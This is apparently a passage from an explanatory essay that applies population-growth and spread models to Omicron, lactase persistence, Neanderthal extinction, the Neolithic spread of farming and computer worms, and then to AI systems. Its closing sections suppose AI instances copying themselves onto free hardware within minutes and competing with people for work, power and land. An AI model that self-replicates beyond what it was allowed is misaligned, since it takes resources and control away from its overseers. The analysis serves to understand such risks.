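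The law also assumes full mixing, meaning that every member competes with every other. England's age groups did not mix that thoroughly. Omicron reached half of infections among people aged 18 to 34 on 10 December and among schoolchildren on 25 December, so the national curve combined several curves that started at different times. The advantage itself also differed between countries. Van Dorp and colleagues estimated that Omicron's reproduction number (the average number of people each case infects) was about 1.7 times that of its rivals across forty countries, with a range from 1.3 to roughly 2. The ratio was higher where more people had recently been infected, which fits Omicron's ability to evade immunity.

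A variant can also lose an advantage because its rivals change. *Estimating the strength of selection for new SARS-CoV-2 variants* (2021), an earlier study by the same group, fitted an advantage of 0.33 in the reproduction number for R.1, a variant spreading in Japan. In the fitted model, R.1's share kept rising, but its actual share began to fall after mid-March 2021, as did that of the Beta variant in the Netherlands, probably in part because other variants were gaining on both. Projections for AI models would have the same weakness, since every release by a competitor changes what s is measured against.

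### Lactase persistence

Most mammals stop digesting milk sugar after weaning, but a genetic variant common in Europe keeps the necessary enzyme, lactase, working in adults. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) calls this the most strongly selected single-gene trait of the past 10,000 years in Europe and many populations elsewhere, so it shows roughly how fast an inherited advantage can spread among people.

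*An approximate full-likelihood method for inferring selection and allele frequency trajectories* estimates s at 0.0161 per generation from modern genomes, close to an earlier figure of 0.018 from ancient DNA. About 72% of the relevant gene copies in Britain now carry the variant. If s is the advantage of a single gene copy, the law gives 344 generations, or 8,600 years, for a rise from 1% to 72%.

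The archaeological record is shorter than that. The University of Bristol's *Famine and disease drove the evolution of lactose tolerance in Europe* describes a study of DNA from more than 1,700 prehistoric Europeans and Asians. The variant first appears in these samples around 5,000 years ago and had reached appreciable frequencies by 3,000 years ago. To rise from 1% to 72% in 5,000 years, it would need an advantage of about 2.8%. The lower estimate would fit only if the variant had already made up 9% of gene copies 5,000 years ago, and a variant that common should have turned up in earlier remains.

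Both figures are uncertain. *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation* estimates an advantage of 0.025 for Finns, with a range from 0.003 to 0.19, and cites an older estimate of 0.09 to 0.19. With an advantage of 0.19, the whole rise would have taken about 700 years.

The law also fits genes less well than viruses. One copy of the variant is enough to digest milk, so the variant spreads more slowly once most people have one. For the same reason, the share of people who can digest milk is higher than the variant's share of gene copies. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* found the trait in 72% of people in medieval Germany, which corresponds to only about 47% of gene copies if people paired at random. The 72% figure was already close to the modern level in the region, so the rise there may have stopped by AD 1200. *Global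 patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* puts the end of strong selection earlier, about 100 generations ago.

Selection may have been strongest during famines and outbreaks of disease. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* proposes that people without the variant drank milk anyway and suffered for it mainly at those times. Its indirect measures of these crises explain the timing of selection better than the amount of milk people used does. If that is right, an s of 2% or 3% is an average over a few deadly episodes and long stretches in which the variant hardly mattered.

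Migration also spread the variant. *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence* shows that in South Asia, the variant's frequency in each group tracks the group's ancestry from Steppe herders almost perfectly. Most of the difference between groups there reflects ancestry, and estimating s directly from the rise in frequency would attribute growth from migration to the variant's advantage.

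## Did a small demographic advantage remove the Neanderthals?

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for more than 300,000 years, then disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival. Researchers cannot repeat the event or count the people involved, so they use population models to debate its cause.

### Dates and numbers

Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, place modern humans in the Middle East by 55,000 years ago and date their overlap with Neanderthals in Europe to between about 45,000 and 40,000 years ago. Currie and Meneganzin (2022), in *Not by demography alone*, allow for at least 6,000 years of overlap in Europe, and up to 20,000 if the Levant (the eastern Mediterranean) is included. The date of the Neanderthals' disappearance is also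 uncertain. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* dates the last Neanderthals in southern Iberia to about 36,000 years ago, but other researchers suspect that modern carbon contaminated late samples from the region, and date the youngest Neanderthal sites to 41,000 or 42,000 years ago.

Estimates of the total Neanderthal population range from 5,000 to 70,000. Genetic variation suggests that the population had been small for a long time, and one genome from a Siberian cave suggests that they lived in groups of no more than 60 people.

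A population of 70,000 that shrinks by 0.22% a year falls to one person after 5,000 years. A population of 5,000 that shrinks by 0.085% a year does so after 10,000 years. At 25 years per generation, these rates amount to roughly 2% to 6% per generation. To produce extinction, a model therefore needs only a small decline that lasts for thousands of years.

### Zubrow's 2%

In 1989 the archaeologist Ezra Zubrow published a model that people still cite for the claim that a mortality difference of about 2% would have wiped out the Neanderthals in some 30 generations, or 1,000 years. Under the logistic law for shares, however, a population with an advantage of 2% per generation takes 460 generations to grow from 1% to 99% of the total.

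Most of the discrepancy could come from the unit of time. The claim as people usually quote it does not specify what the 2% is a percentage of, and the possible meanings lead to very different results:

| Meaning of "2%" | Advantage per year | Time from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| A death rate 2% lower than the rival's, with lives averaging 35 years | 0.057% | 16,000 years |
| 2 percentage points per generation | 0.08% | 11,500 years |
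| 2 percentage points of survival in each five-year age group | 0.4% | 2,300 years |
| 2 percentage points of survival each year | 2% | 460 years |

Replacement in 1,000 years needs an advantage of about 0.92% a year, which lies between the last two rows. Zubrow's result is therefore plausible only if the 2% advantage applies several times within each generation. That would not be a small advantage, since two percentage points a year compound to about 65% over a 25-year generation.

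In *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, the physicist Flores gave both species the same birth rate, which falls as their combined numbers rise, and gave modern humans a slightly lower death rate. From lifetimes of 30 to 40 years and an extinction that took 5,000 to 10,000 years, he calculated that modern humans' death rate was only 0.3% to 0.8% lower.

But the "extinction time" in his formula is only the time it takes for the ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans to fall by a factor of 2.718. If the two populations started out equal, Neanderthals would still make up 27% of the total at that point. For Neanderthals to fall from 99% to 1% in the same period, the death rates would have to differ by about 3% to 7%.

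### An advantage in culture

Flores did not explain why modern humans would die less often. *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) proposes a reason that requires no difference in natural ability. It modifies the Lotka–Volterra equations so that each species' carrying capacity depends on its level of culture, such as the number or sophistication of its tools. Larger populations produce more innovations, and more innovations support larger populations. Either species on its own can therefore settle in one of two states, small with simple culture or large with advanced culture.

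Suppose a region can support 100 people of either species with simple culture and 300 with advanced culture, and both competition coefficients are 0.5, meaning that each person takes up half a place in the other species' capacity. If only the modern humans have advanced culture, 300 of them take up 150 Neanderthal places. The region has only 100 such places, so the Neanderthals die out. With coefficients of 0.3, the modern humans would take up only 90 places and some Neanderthals would persist.

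In this model, modern humans can replace Neanderthals even if they start as the smaller group, provided they keep their culture while they are few. Gilpin and colleagues found replacement more likely when populations grow faster than culture changes, presumably because modern humans can then fill the region before their skills erode.

The model shows that a cultural gap could have been enough for modern humans to replace the Neanderthals, but archaeologists disagree about whether one existed. Neanderthals wore ornaments before modern humans reached Europe, and in the Levant the two species' tools from just before the replacement are indistinguishable.

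### No advantage at all

A year after publishing the cultural model, Marcus Feldman co-wrote one in which neither species has any advantage. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) simulates bands of hunter-gatherers in Africa and Europe. At each step, one band dies out at random, and a copy of another band of either species from the same continent takes its place. Occasionally a band from Africa arrives in Europe and has the same chance as any other of filling the gap.

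If migration runs only from Africa to Europe, modern humans always replace the Neanderthals eventually. Their numbers in Europe may fall to zero many times, but more bands keep arriving. Once the Neanderthals fall to zero, no new Neanderthal bands arrive to restore them. The number of steps until the Neanderthals disappear rises with the square of the number of bands Europe can hold.

Kolodny and Feldman tested the model against a 12,000-year overlap between the two species. With 100 bands of 50 people, they could reject it only if territories changed hands less than about once every 500 years. When they allowed migration in both directions, with ten times as many bands in Africa as in Europe, each Neanderthal band had to be 100 times as likely as an African band to send out migrants for the two species to have equal chances of replacing each other.

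Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018) replied in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* that chance is too slow. They placed 50 Neanderthal and 50 modern bands in a single line and let them compete for each vacancy at the border. Replacement took about 50,000 cycles when modern humans had a 55% chance of winning each contest, and 250,000 when the chances were even. To fit those cycles into 10,000 years, the average band would last 20 years with the advantage but only four years without it, which is too short to raise a child.

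Much of this disagreement comes from the layout of the bands. When the bands form a single line, only one border can move, and each territory changes hands about 2,500 times before one species is gone. Kolodny and Feldman ran a spatial version with 100 bands along a chain ten places long, in which each territory typically changed hands 28 times, or once every 430 years over 12,000 years. With 500 bands, that rose to 694 times, or once every 17 years. So chance alone is a plausible cause if Europe held about a hundred bands that moved around freely, and much less plausible if it held many more.

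Shultz and colleagues also object that one-way migration implicitly gives one species an advantage, since it is hard to explain why one could settle in the other's territory but not the reverse. That is a fair objection to calling the model "neutral", but modern humans need not have been better at anything. They may simply have come from a continent that supported more people.

### Too few to last

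Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) left modern humans out of their model in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*. They simulated Neanderthals using birth and death rates based largely on recent hunter-gatherers, then added three problems of small populations: inbreeding, random swings in births and deaths, and Allee effects, in which reproduction falls when there are too few people to find mates or help raise children.

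Inbreeding threatened only populations that started with 50 people. Allee effects did more damage. The model gives the share of women who breed in a year as

0.33 × N/(N + A)

where N is the population and A is the strength of the effect. With N at 1,000, every simulated population died out once A reached 301. At that value about 25% of women give birth each year instead of 33%, so the interval between births is four years instead of three. Vaesen and colleagues considered this realistic because intervals among living hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years.

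That range shows that a four-year interval is normal for people, but not that a small population causes it. Nobody has measured A for any human population. For a larger population to die out, A also has to be much larger. Vaesen and colleagues found that 70,000 Neanderthals would die out with an interval of 3.84 years, which by their formula requires A to be about 19,600. It is hard to see why having only 70,000 people on the continent would make it difficult for those living in bands of a few dozen to find mates.

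The timing is also hard to explain, because Neanderthals had been few for hundreds of thousands of years before they went extinct. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* suggests that a small population will eventually have a long enough run of bad luck to die out, and that modern humans may have hastened the extinction by settling between Neanderthal bands and isolating them from one another. If so, modern humans were a cause of the extinction even if they didn't compete with Neanderthals for food.

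In *Living on the edge*, Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019) looked for the smallest change in births or deaths that would have driven the Neanderthals extinct. They started with 35,000 females in three regions and lowered the fertility of women aged 18 to 20, who make up about a tenth of the female population.

| Cut in young women's fertility | Chance of extinction | Average time to extinction |
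|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | – |
| 3% | 53% | 11,200 years |
| 5% | 75% | 7,100 years |
| 8% | 93% | 4,800 years |

These rates are annual, so a small reduction applies every year for thousands of years. "Extinction" here means falling below 5,000 individuals, on the assumption that a population that small could not recover. By that standard, Neanderthals were close to extinction from the start if the lowest estimate of their numbers is right.

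A 0.4% cut in infant survival had about the same effect, leading to extinction in 10,000 years. Degioanni and colleagues also report that a 5% cut ended the population in 20 years, which cannot be right. Even with no births, and with every female surviving at the lowest rate they use for anyone past infancy, about 14,000 of the 35,000 would still be alive after 20 years. Scaled from their other results, the figure should be nearer 1,000 years.

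They suggest that a worsening climate or competition with modern humans may have caused hunger and so lowered fertility. Their model shows that a small drop in fertility would have been enough to remove the Neanderthals, but it doesn't identify what caused the drop.

### Absorption

Neanderthals could also have disappeared as a distinct population without dying out. People outside Africa today carry 1% to 4% Neanderthal DNA, so some Neanderthals have living descendants. Edwards's *A Math Equation May Help Solve the Neanderthal Extinction Mystery* describes a model by Amadei, Lin and Fattorini in which small groups of modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal populations and interbreed with them. Over 10,000 to 30,000 years, the newcomers' genes almost entirely replace the Neanderthals' genes.

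Simple arithmetic shows why this needs no advantage. If immigrants make up a fraction m of the parents in each generation, the Neanderthal share of ancestry after t generations is (1 − m)^t. For that share to fall to 2% in 10,000 years, m must be about 1%. In a population of 5,000, that is 50 immigrants per generation, or two a year. Over 30,000 years, a third as many per generation would be enough. The total population never has to shrink.

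ASU Now's *Archeologists investigate Ice Age hominins' adaptability to climate change* describes an earlier model, from 2011, in which more numerous modern humans slowly absorbed the Neanderthals. *Extremely rare interbreeding events can explain Neanderthal DNA in modern humans* (2011) combined interbreeding with chance, and found that exchanging one pair of people about every 77 generations best explains the Neanderthal DNA in people today. In that model, Neanderthals disappear after about 0.58N generations, where N is the population size. For them to disappear within 10,000 years, N would have to be about 700.

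The small amount of surviving Neanderthal DNA may count against widespread mixing. Wakano and colleagues cite simulations by Currat and Excoffier in which modern humans advance across Europe and interbreed with the Neanderthals they meet. Even a little interbreeding at the front of the advance left modern humans with far more Neanderthal DNA than people carry today, so Currat and Excoffier concluded that something must have hindered it. Absorption can still produce a low share of Neanderthal DNA if enough immigrants keep arriving afterwards, but the final share then depends on how long they kept coming, which nobody has measured independently.

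### Adding climate and geography

None of these models puts the two species on a realistic map with a changing climate. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, combined archaeological sites with climate simulations to estimate where each species could live. They found that the two used similar environments and concluded that competition rather than climate removed the Neanderthals.

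A supercomputer simulation from South Korea's Institute for Basic Science also included migration, interbreeding and abrupt climate shifts. According to Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*, only competition could reproduce a rapid disappearance between 43,000 and 38,000 years ago. The advantage remains unexplained, though Archaeology Magazine's *Computer Model Simulates Neanderthal Extinction Scenarios* lists better hunting, stronger immune systems and higher birth rates as possibilities. Vaesen and colleagues remark that models which assume modern humans were superior have, unsurprisingly, confirmed that Neanderthals would probably have died out.

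Still, climate alone looks like a poor explanation. Neanderthals had survived earlier cold periods, and *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* found that the territory suitable for them was stable or growing while their numbers fell. The paper suggests that scattered groups in worsening areas could not reach better ones.

### Why so many models fit

Superior culture, chance, low numbers, lower fertility, interbreeding and cannibalism among Neanderthals can each make the Neanderthals disappear on roughly the right schedule. *Were Neanderthals responsible for their own extinction?* (Rubio-Campillo and Agusti, 2017) proposes cannibalism as the cause. Some of these explanations could be true together, but they cannot all be the main cause.

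They all fit because there is so little data. The extinction happened once, its duration is uncertain by a factor of three or more, and estimates of the population differ by a factor of 14. Almost anything that causes a lasting shortfall of a few per cent per generation can match those numbers if the modeller can choose the other values. A model that reproduces the disappearance therefore shows that the cause it assumes could have been sufficient, which is weak evidence that it was the actual cause.

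Kolodny and Feldman argue that their neutral model should be preferred because it assumes less. Currie and Meneganzin reject this, arguing that birth rates and population sizes are never a separate cause because they always reflect the environment and the competition that people face. Simplicity is a good reason to test the neutral model first, but failing to reject it does not show that the two species were equally matched.

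Better evidence would have to be something the models predict differently. The regional differences in how long the two species overlapped do not distinguish them. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* found that the overlap lasted longer where there were more small and medium-sized plant-eating animals, as one would expect if the species competed for food. But regions with more prey could also support more bands, and in Kolodny and Feldman's model replacement takes longer when there are more bands.

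Failed early settlements are similarly hard to interpret. Genomes from Zlatý kůň in Czechia and Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria belong to modern humans who reached Europe about 45,000 years ago and left few or no descendants there. If chance decided the outcome, modern humans should sometimes have become common and then dwindled. But Wakano and colleagues' spatial version of the cultural model also predicts a sparse first wave of modern humans, followed by a denser one. To distinguish between these explanations, archaeologists would need to know how common the early settlers became. A large population that later collapsed would count against the idea that modern humans had a strong advantage.

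Ancient DNA offers a stronger test of absorption. If modern humans steadily joined Neanderthal groups, the last Neanderthals should carry substantial recent modern human ancestry. *Extremely rare interbreeding events can explain Neanderthal DNA in modern humans* predicts that late Neanderthals from the Middle East would have more than 1% to 4% modern human ancestry. Finding that early modern humans had Neanderthal ancestors is less informative, because any model that allows some interbreeding predicts it.

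The most useful evidence would be Neanderthal numbers in each region just before modern humans arrived. If the population was already collapsing, explanations based on low numbers or low fertility become much stronger. Genomes suggest a long decline, and *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* links unusual bones in one family to inbreeding, but Wakano and colleagues cite research suggesting that the Neanderthal population in Germany was at its largest just before modern humans came. More precise dates would also help, because local competition cannot have been the cause wherever Neanderthals vanished centuries before the first modern humans appeared.

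## How fast does a growing population spread across land or a network?

Populations spread over a continent do not mix as fully as the logistic law for shares assumes. A newcomer in the Balkans with a large advantage has no effect on Denmark until its descendants arrive there, so replacement can take far longer than one would expect from the advantage alone.

### Why a front moves at a constant speed

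In 1937 Ronald Fisher in England and Andrey Kolmogorov and two colleagues in Moscow separately added movement to the logistic equation. The result is now called the Fisher–KPP equation:

∂N/∂t = rN(1 − N/K) + D ∂²N/∂x²

N is now the density of the population at position x. The last term describes random movement, which overall carries members from crowded places to emptier ones. The diffusion coefficient D measures how far members move. On a flat surface, it is the average squared distance they move in a generation, divided by four times the generation time, so its unit is square kilometres per year.

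A population that starts in one place fills it and then expands behind a front. The speed depends on the thin leading edge, where there are too few members for crowding to matter. Suppose the density there falls with distance as e^(−kx). Growth raises the density at each point at rate r, and arrivals from the denser side raise it at rate Dk². For the edge to keep its shape while moving at speed v, vk must equal r + Dk², so

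v = r/k + Dk

The lowest speed this allows is v = 2√(rD), which occurs when k = √(r/D). A population that starts in a confined area settles at that speed.

The speed does not depend on the carrying capacity K, so a population that lives at high density spreads no faster than a sparse one with the same r and D. The speed is proportional to the square root of r, so quadrupling the growth rate only doubles it. *Inference for population dynamics in the Neolithic period* (2013) adds that the front, where the land goes from empty to full, is about √(D/r) wide. In two dimensions, the front moves at a nearly constant speed once it is almost straight on that scale.

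The population as a whole therefore stops growing exponentially. A front that advances 1 km a year in all directions encloses 3.1 million square kilometres after a thousand years and 12.6 million after two thousand, so the population only quadruples in the second millennium, even though people at the edge still double every generation. In 1951 the ecologist John Skellam found this pattern in muskrats that had escaped in Bohemia. The square root of the area they occupied rose in a nearly straight line with time.

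If a rival already occupies the land, the growth rate from the invasion test replaces r. In the simplest case, that rate is r₁(1 − α₁₂K₂/K₁). If the rival takes up 40% of the newcomer's carrying capacity, the newcomer spreads about 23% more slowly than it would into empty land.

### Farming in Europe

The best-studied case is the spread of farming from the Near East across Europe, which began about 9,000 years ago. In 1971 Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza compared the dates of 53 early farming sites with their distance from Jericho and found a speed of 1.0 km a year. *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) repeated the comparison with 735 sites, and for some assumed starting points the correlation between distance and age exceeded 0.8. Fort's review of 20 prehistoric expansions, *Tendencies in the Tempo of Prehistoric Agricultural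 Expansions* (2025), puts the speed at 0.9 to 1.3 km a year.

Predicting that speed requires r and D for people who left no records, so researchers borrow both from recent populations. *The Neolithic spread in Europe* (Fort, 2025) reports that settlers on the Bass Strait islands, between Australia and Tasmania, increased by 2.6% a year in the nineteenth century. Researchers commonly use an r of 0.032 a year and an average squared distance moved of 1,544 km² per 25-year generation, which makes D about 15.4 km² a year. With these values, the formula gives 2√(0.032 × 15.4) = 1.4 km a year, which is somewhat too fast.

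Fort and Méndez (1999), in *Time-Delayed Theory of the Neolithic Transition in Europe*, traced the excess to the Fisher–KPP equation's assumption that newborns begin to move at once. In fact, children stay with their parents until they grow up. Accounting for this delay divides the speed by 1 + rT/2, where T is the generation time. If T is 25 years, the divisor is 1.4 and the predicted speed falls to 1.0 km a year. *Multidelayed random walks* later refined the correction by letting people wait different lengths of time between moves.

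The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the inputs are uncertain. Fort's review reaches a similar answer without any delay, using moves of 20 to 30 km per generation and a population that doubles every 25 years, which give 0.7 to 1.0 km a year. Adding the delay lowers those speeds to between 0.5 and 0.74. Keeping the larger moves but using a generation of 32 years, which Fort considers typical of preindustrial farmers, gives a corrected speed of 0.8. The theory explains why farming advanced at roughly 1 km a year rather than 0.1 or 10, but not the difference between 0.8 and 1.2.

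### Migration or adoption

Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza took the match as a sign that farmers had migrated and few hunter-gatherers had joined them. But adoption also pushes a front forward. If each farmer brings η hunter-gatherers into farming per generation, the speed becomes

v = 2√((r + η/T)D)

Because r and D are uncertain, the dated sites alone show only that adoption contributed between 0% and 48% of the speed. Fort narrowed this range to 0.7–2.3% by using an estimate of η from ancient DNA.

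LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, found an even lower figure. They simulated farmers who move, have children and compete for space with hunter-gatherers, who sometimes learn to farm. They compared the simulations with the genomes of 618 Neolithic Europeans, whose share of ancestry from the first farmers falls with distance from Anatolia. In the simulation that best matched the genomes, about one farmer in a thousand converted a hunter-gatherer each year, which added 0.5% to the speed of the expansion.

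Even if local people learn to farm too rarely to change the front's speed, they can still change the ancestry of the farming population. In the simulations, when learning was about three times the estimated rate, the first farmers contributed less than half of the ancestry across most of the map, though the front moved at almost the same pace. Converts have children as fast as other farmers do, and those near the edge help found the next settlements, so the share of local ancestry grows with distance from where farming began. A region whose inhabitants kept most of their ancestry may therefore still have received farming from a front driven by population growth.

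*Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* estimates that about 80% of the ancestry in mixed Neolithic genomes came from farmers. Some of the remaining 20% entered after the farming front had passed, too late to speed it up. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, modelled the spread along the Danube and found that mixing in each place increased for about 70 generations after farmers arrived, although the data fit anything from 2 to 136.

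The clearest exception is the wetlands of the lower Rhine and Meuse. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) found that people there kept about 50% hunter-gatherer ancestry for three thousand years longer than most of Europe did. All 43 of the Early and Middle Neolithic men tested carried male lineages typical of hunter-gatherers, while 50 of 71 maternal lineages came from farmers, so women from farming communities had evidently joined the locals. Olalde and colleagues suggest that the wetlands did not suit full-scale farming. In the model's terms, growth at the leading edge was too low there for a front to advance.

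An earlier paper, *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition*, gave learning a larger role. It mapped how fast farming spread, using dates from about 900 sites, and compared the results with predicted speeds. It concluded that farming spread mainly by adoption in northern Europe, in the Alps and west of the Black Sea, where it advanced slowly. Slow spread is weak evidence of adoption, because cold, altitude and resident hunter-gatherers could each also have slowed farming down.

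Things that are easy to adopt can spread without people migrating. Pottery spread among hunter-gatherers across eastern Europe at 6 to 10 km a year, faster than any inland migration of farmers in Fort's review. *Western Crops Reached Gansu Without Western People* (Anthropology.net, 2026) reports that wheat, barley, cattle and sheep reached north-western China about 4,000 years ago with no genetic trace of the people who had domesticated them.

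### When the speed is not constant

A few long journeys can speed up a population's spread more than their effect on the average distance suggests. Fort uses records of the Issongos, a preindustrial farming people who typically moved about 12 km per generation, though 1% moved 100 km. That 1% accounts for 28% of the average squared distance. Fisher's formula, which uses this average as its only measure of distance, gives a speed of 0.64 km a year at the fastest plausible growth rate. Fort's fuller model, which uses every distance separately, gives 0.92 km a year. If the farthest 1% had moved 55 km instead of 100, the fuller model would give about 0.68.

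A population spreads at a constant speed only if the frequency of long moves falls at least exponentially with distance. If it falls more slowly, the spread accelerates, because distant colonies grow and send out colonies of their own before the main population arrives. If nobody can travel more than a certain distance, the speed eventually levels off, but a finite continent may be full before that happens.

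Tsoupas and colleagues could hardly reproduce the spread along the Danube without such jumps. Their best estimate is that 2% of farmers' moves were long, averaging 800 km. When they shortened the jumps to 300 km, the simulations no longer matched the genetic data. A colony 800 km ahead of a front that advances 1 km a year has 800 years to fill its surroundings before the front reaches it. Along the western Mediterranean coast, farming spread at 7.5 to 10.6 km a year, which Fort explains by sea voyages of 240 to 427 km per generation.

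Resident populations can slow a front to a halt. Between the Balkans and the North Sea, the spread of farming slowed from 1.6 km a year to zero as farmers met more hunter-gatherers. Fort accounts for this by multiplying the growth rate r by 1 − m, where m is the local density of hunter-gatherers relative to their density at the end of the route. This definition of m forces the speed to be zero at the end of the route, so only the gradual slowdown before that point is evidence for crowding.

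A front can also stall if small groups fail to grow, which is called the Allee effect. Vaesen and colleagues included this effect in their simulations of Neanderthals. Scattered pioneers then die out, and the front advances only as fast as people can arrive from the settled land behind it. In the standard equation for this case, the front retreats if a local population must exceed half its carrying capacity to grow.

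Fisher's formula also breaks down for very fast growth, because it lets the speed rise without limit. *Population spread and cultural transmission in Neolithic transitions* describes a model that caps the speed at the longest distance a member can move divided by the generation time. For the Issongos, that cap would be about 3.4 km a year, however many children they had. Something that can reach the other side of the world within one generation has no front, so a map is the wrong way to describe its spread.

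### From land to networks

A network consists of places and the links between them, regardless of where the places are on a map. If a population starts in one place and spreads to all linked places at each step, the number of steps it needs to reach the whole network depends heavily on how the links are arranged.

| Arrangement | Steps to reach a million places | Steps to reach a hundred million |
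|---|---|---|
| A line, starting from one end | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| A square grid, starting from the centre | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Random links, ten new places from each | about 6 | about 8 |

When links are random, the number of nodes reached multiplies by ten at each step, so the time to reach the whole network grows with the logarithm of its size. The logistic law for shares describes this case. Adding a few long links to a grid brings its spread time much closer to that of a random network, as rare long jumps do on land.

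Real networks have busy links and quiet ones. Dirk Brockmann and Dirk Helbing (2013), in *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena*, proposed measuring the distance from one place to another by traffic. If a fraction P of the travellers who leave the first place go to the second, the effective distance is

d = 1 − ln P

The length of an indirect route is the sum of the lengths of its links, and the distance between two places is the length of the shortest route. A destination that receives 10% of travellers is at distance 3.3, and one that receives 0.1% is at distance 7.9, even if it is geographically close.

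The logarithm comes from exponential growth at the origin. If infections there grow as e^(rt), the number of infected travellers on a route grows as P × e^(rt), and the first is expected when that number reaches about 1. On a route with a tenth of the traffic, the first arrives only 2.3/r later, the time infections take to grow tenfold. Brockmann and Helbing tested the measure on the 2003 SARS epidemic and the 2009 influenza pandemic. Arrival times had little relation to distance in kilometres but rose almost linearly with effective distance through the air traffic network.

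Partial barriers therefore work much better on land than on a network. Cutting D by 99% slows a front to a tenth of its speed for as long as the barrier stands, whereas the same cut to the traffic on a link delays arrival by 4.6/r, or 6.6 doubling times, and doesn't slow the newcomer's growth once it arrives. That delay is more than six months for a population that doubles monthly and less than a week for one that doubles daily. Keeping the newcomer out would require cutting every route completely.

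### Two computer worms

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, show how fast software has spread in practice. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted about 359,000 machines that the Code Red worm infected in less than 14 hours in July 2001. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines in January 2003, and compared its growth rate with Code Red's. The last column assumes that each worm began on one machine and kept doubling at its early rate.

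| Worm | Doubling time | Machines infected | Doublings from one machine | Time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 359,000 | 18.5 | 11.4 hours |
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 75,000 | 16.2 | 2.3 minutes |

Code Red fits the simple calculation reasonably well, although its growth rate is uncertain. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted a logistic curve to the same outbreak and got a rate of 1.8 per hour, or a doubling every 23 minutes. Slammer took about ten minutes to infect 90% of vulnerable machines, much longer than its early growth rate implies, because after about three minutes its own traffic had filled parts of the network.

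Slammer doubled about 260 times as fast as Code Red but infected roughly a fifth as many machines. The number of vulnerable computers limited how many machines each worm could infect.

### Distance for software and for hardware

Distance hardly slows the spread of software. A signal in optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth, while sending a terabyte, a plausible size for a large AI model, takes about 13 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second link. The link's capacity and permission to use it therefore matter far more than its length. How often AI systems could actually copy themselves is a separate question.

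A copy that arrives still needs hardware to run on, and hardware spreads far more slowly than copies do. Chips can be flown to another continent in a day, but data centres and power stations take years to build and then stay in one place, tied to the local grid and water supply.

AI could therefore compete with people for screen-based work worldwide almost at once, while competition for land, power or water would spread from one construction site to the next. For example, an AI instance in Norway can take over translation work in Brazil within seconds of starting up, but it draws its electricity in Norway.

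## What counts as growth, generation and inheritance in AI systems?

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. Saving that file on another machine takes minutes, but running it takes chips and electricity for as long as it runs. "Copying an AI" can mean saving another copy of the file or running another copy of the model, and these appear in different parts of the competition equations.

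### Stored copies and running instances

The members to count in an AI population are instances, which are running copies together with the hardware they occupy. An instance can do someone's job or draw on a power supply, while a stored copy only takes up a little disk space until it is run. Copying speed limits how quickly instances can fill free hardware, so it is part of the growth rate r. The available chips and power set the carrying capacity K.

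Suppose a data centre has room for 10,000 instances, and each instance can copy itself to a free machine in 13 minutes, about the time it takes to send a terabyte over a fast link. Starting from one instance, the number doubles every 13 minutes, and the data centre is full in under three hours. Growth then stops until someone installs more chips. If the number of chips doubles every year, so does the number of instances, and copying a hundred times faster would make no noticeable difference to that growth.

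The logistic equation gives the same result. If K grows at a steady rate g, a population with a higher growth rate r settles at a fraction 1 − g/r of K and then grows at rate g. If copies double every 13 minutes and chips double every year, the population settles about 0.0025% below K. Gause's *Paramecium* had a fixed K, so r largely determined how fast a tube filled. For AI, r can be so high that long-run growth depends almost entirely on how fast K rises.

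Unlike *Paramecium*, AI instances can help raise their own K. In Lo and Zhao's model, an instance earns resources such as revenue, which can pay for more instances. Suppose the hardware for one instance costs $30,000, and the instance earns $15,000 a year after running costs. If its owners spend all of these earnings on more hardware, the population grows at 0.5 per year and doubles every 1.4 years. Growth continues until something else limits it, such as the supply of paying customers, chip factories or electricity.

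| Term | For animals | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate (r) | Births minus deaths, per member | Instances started minus instances shut down, per running instance |
| Carrying capacity (K) | The number that food and space can sustain | The number that chips and power can run |
| Generation time | From a parent's birth to its offspring's birth | From one training and deployment cycle to the next |
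| Inheritance | Genes | Copied weights, or the data and training recipe behind the next model |

### Individuals and generations

Lo and Zhao instead define the individual, which they call an "AI instance", as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A larger model counts as several instances, so their population size measures computing power rather than the number of running models.

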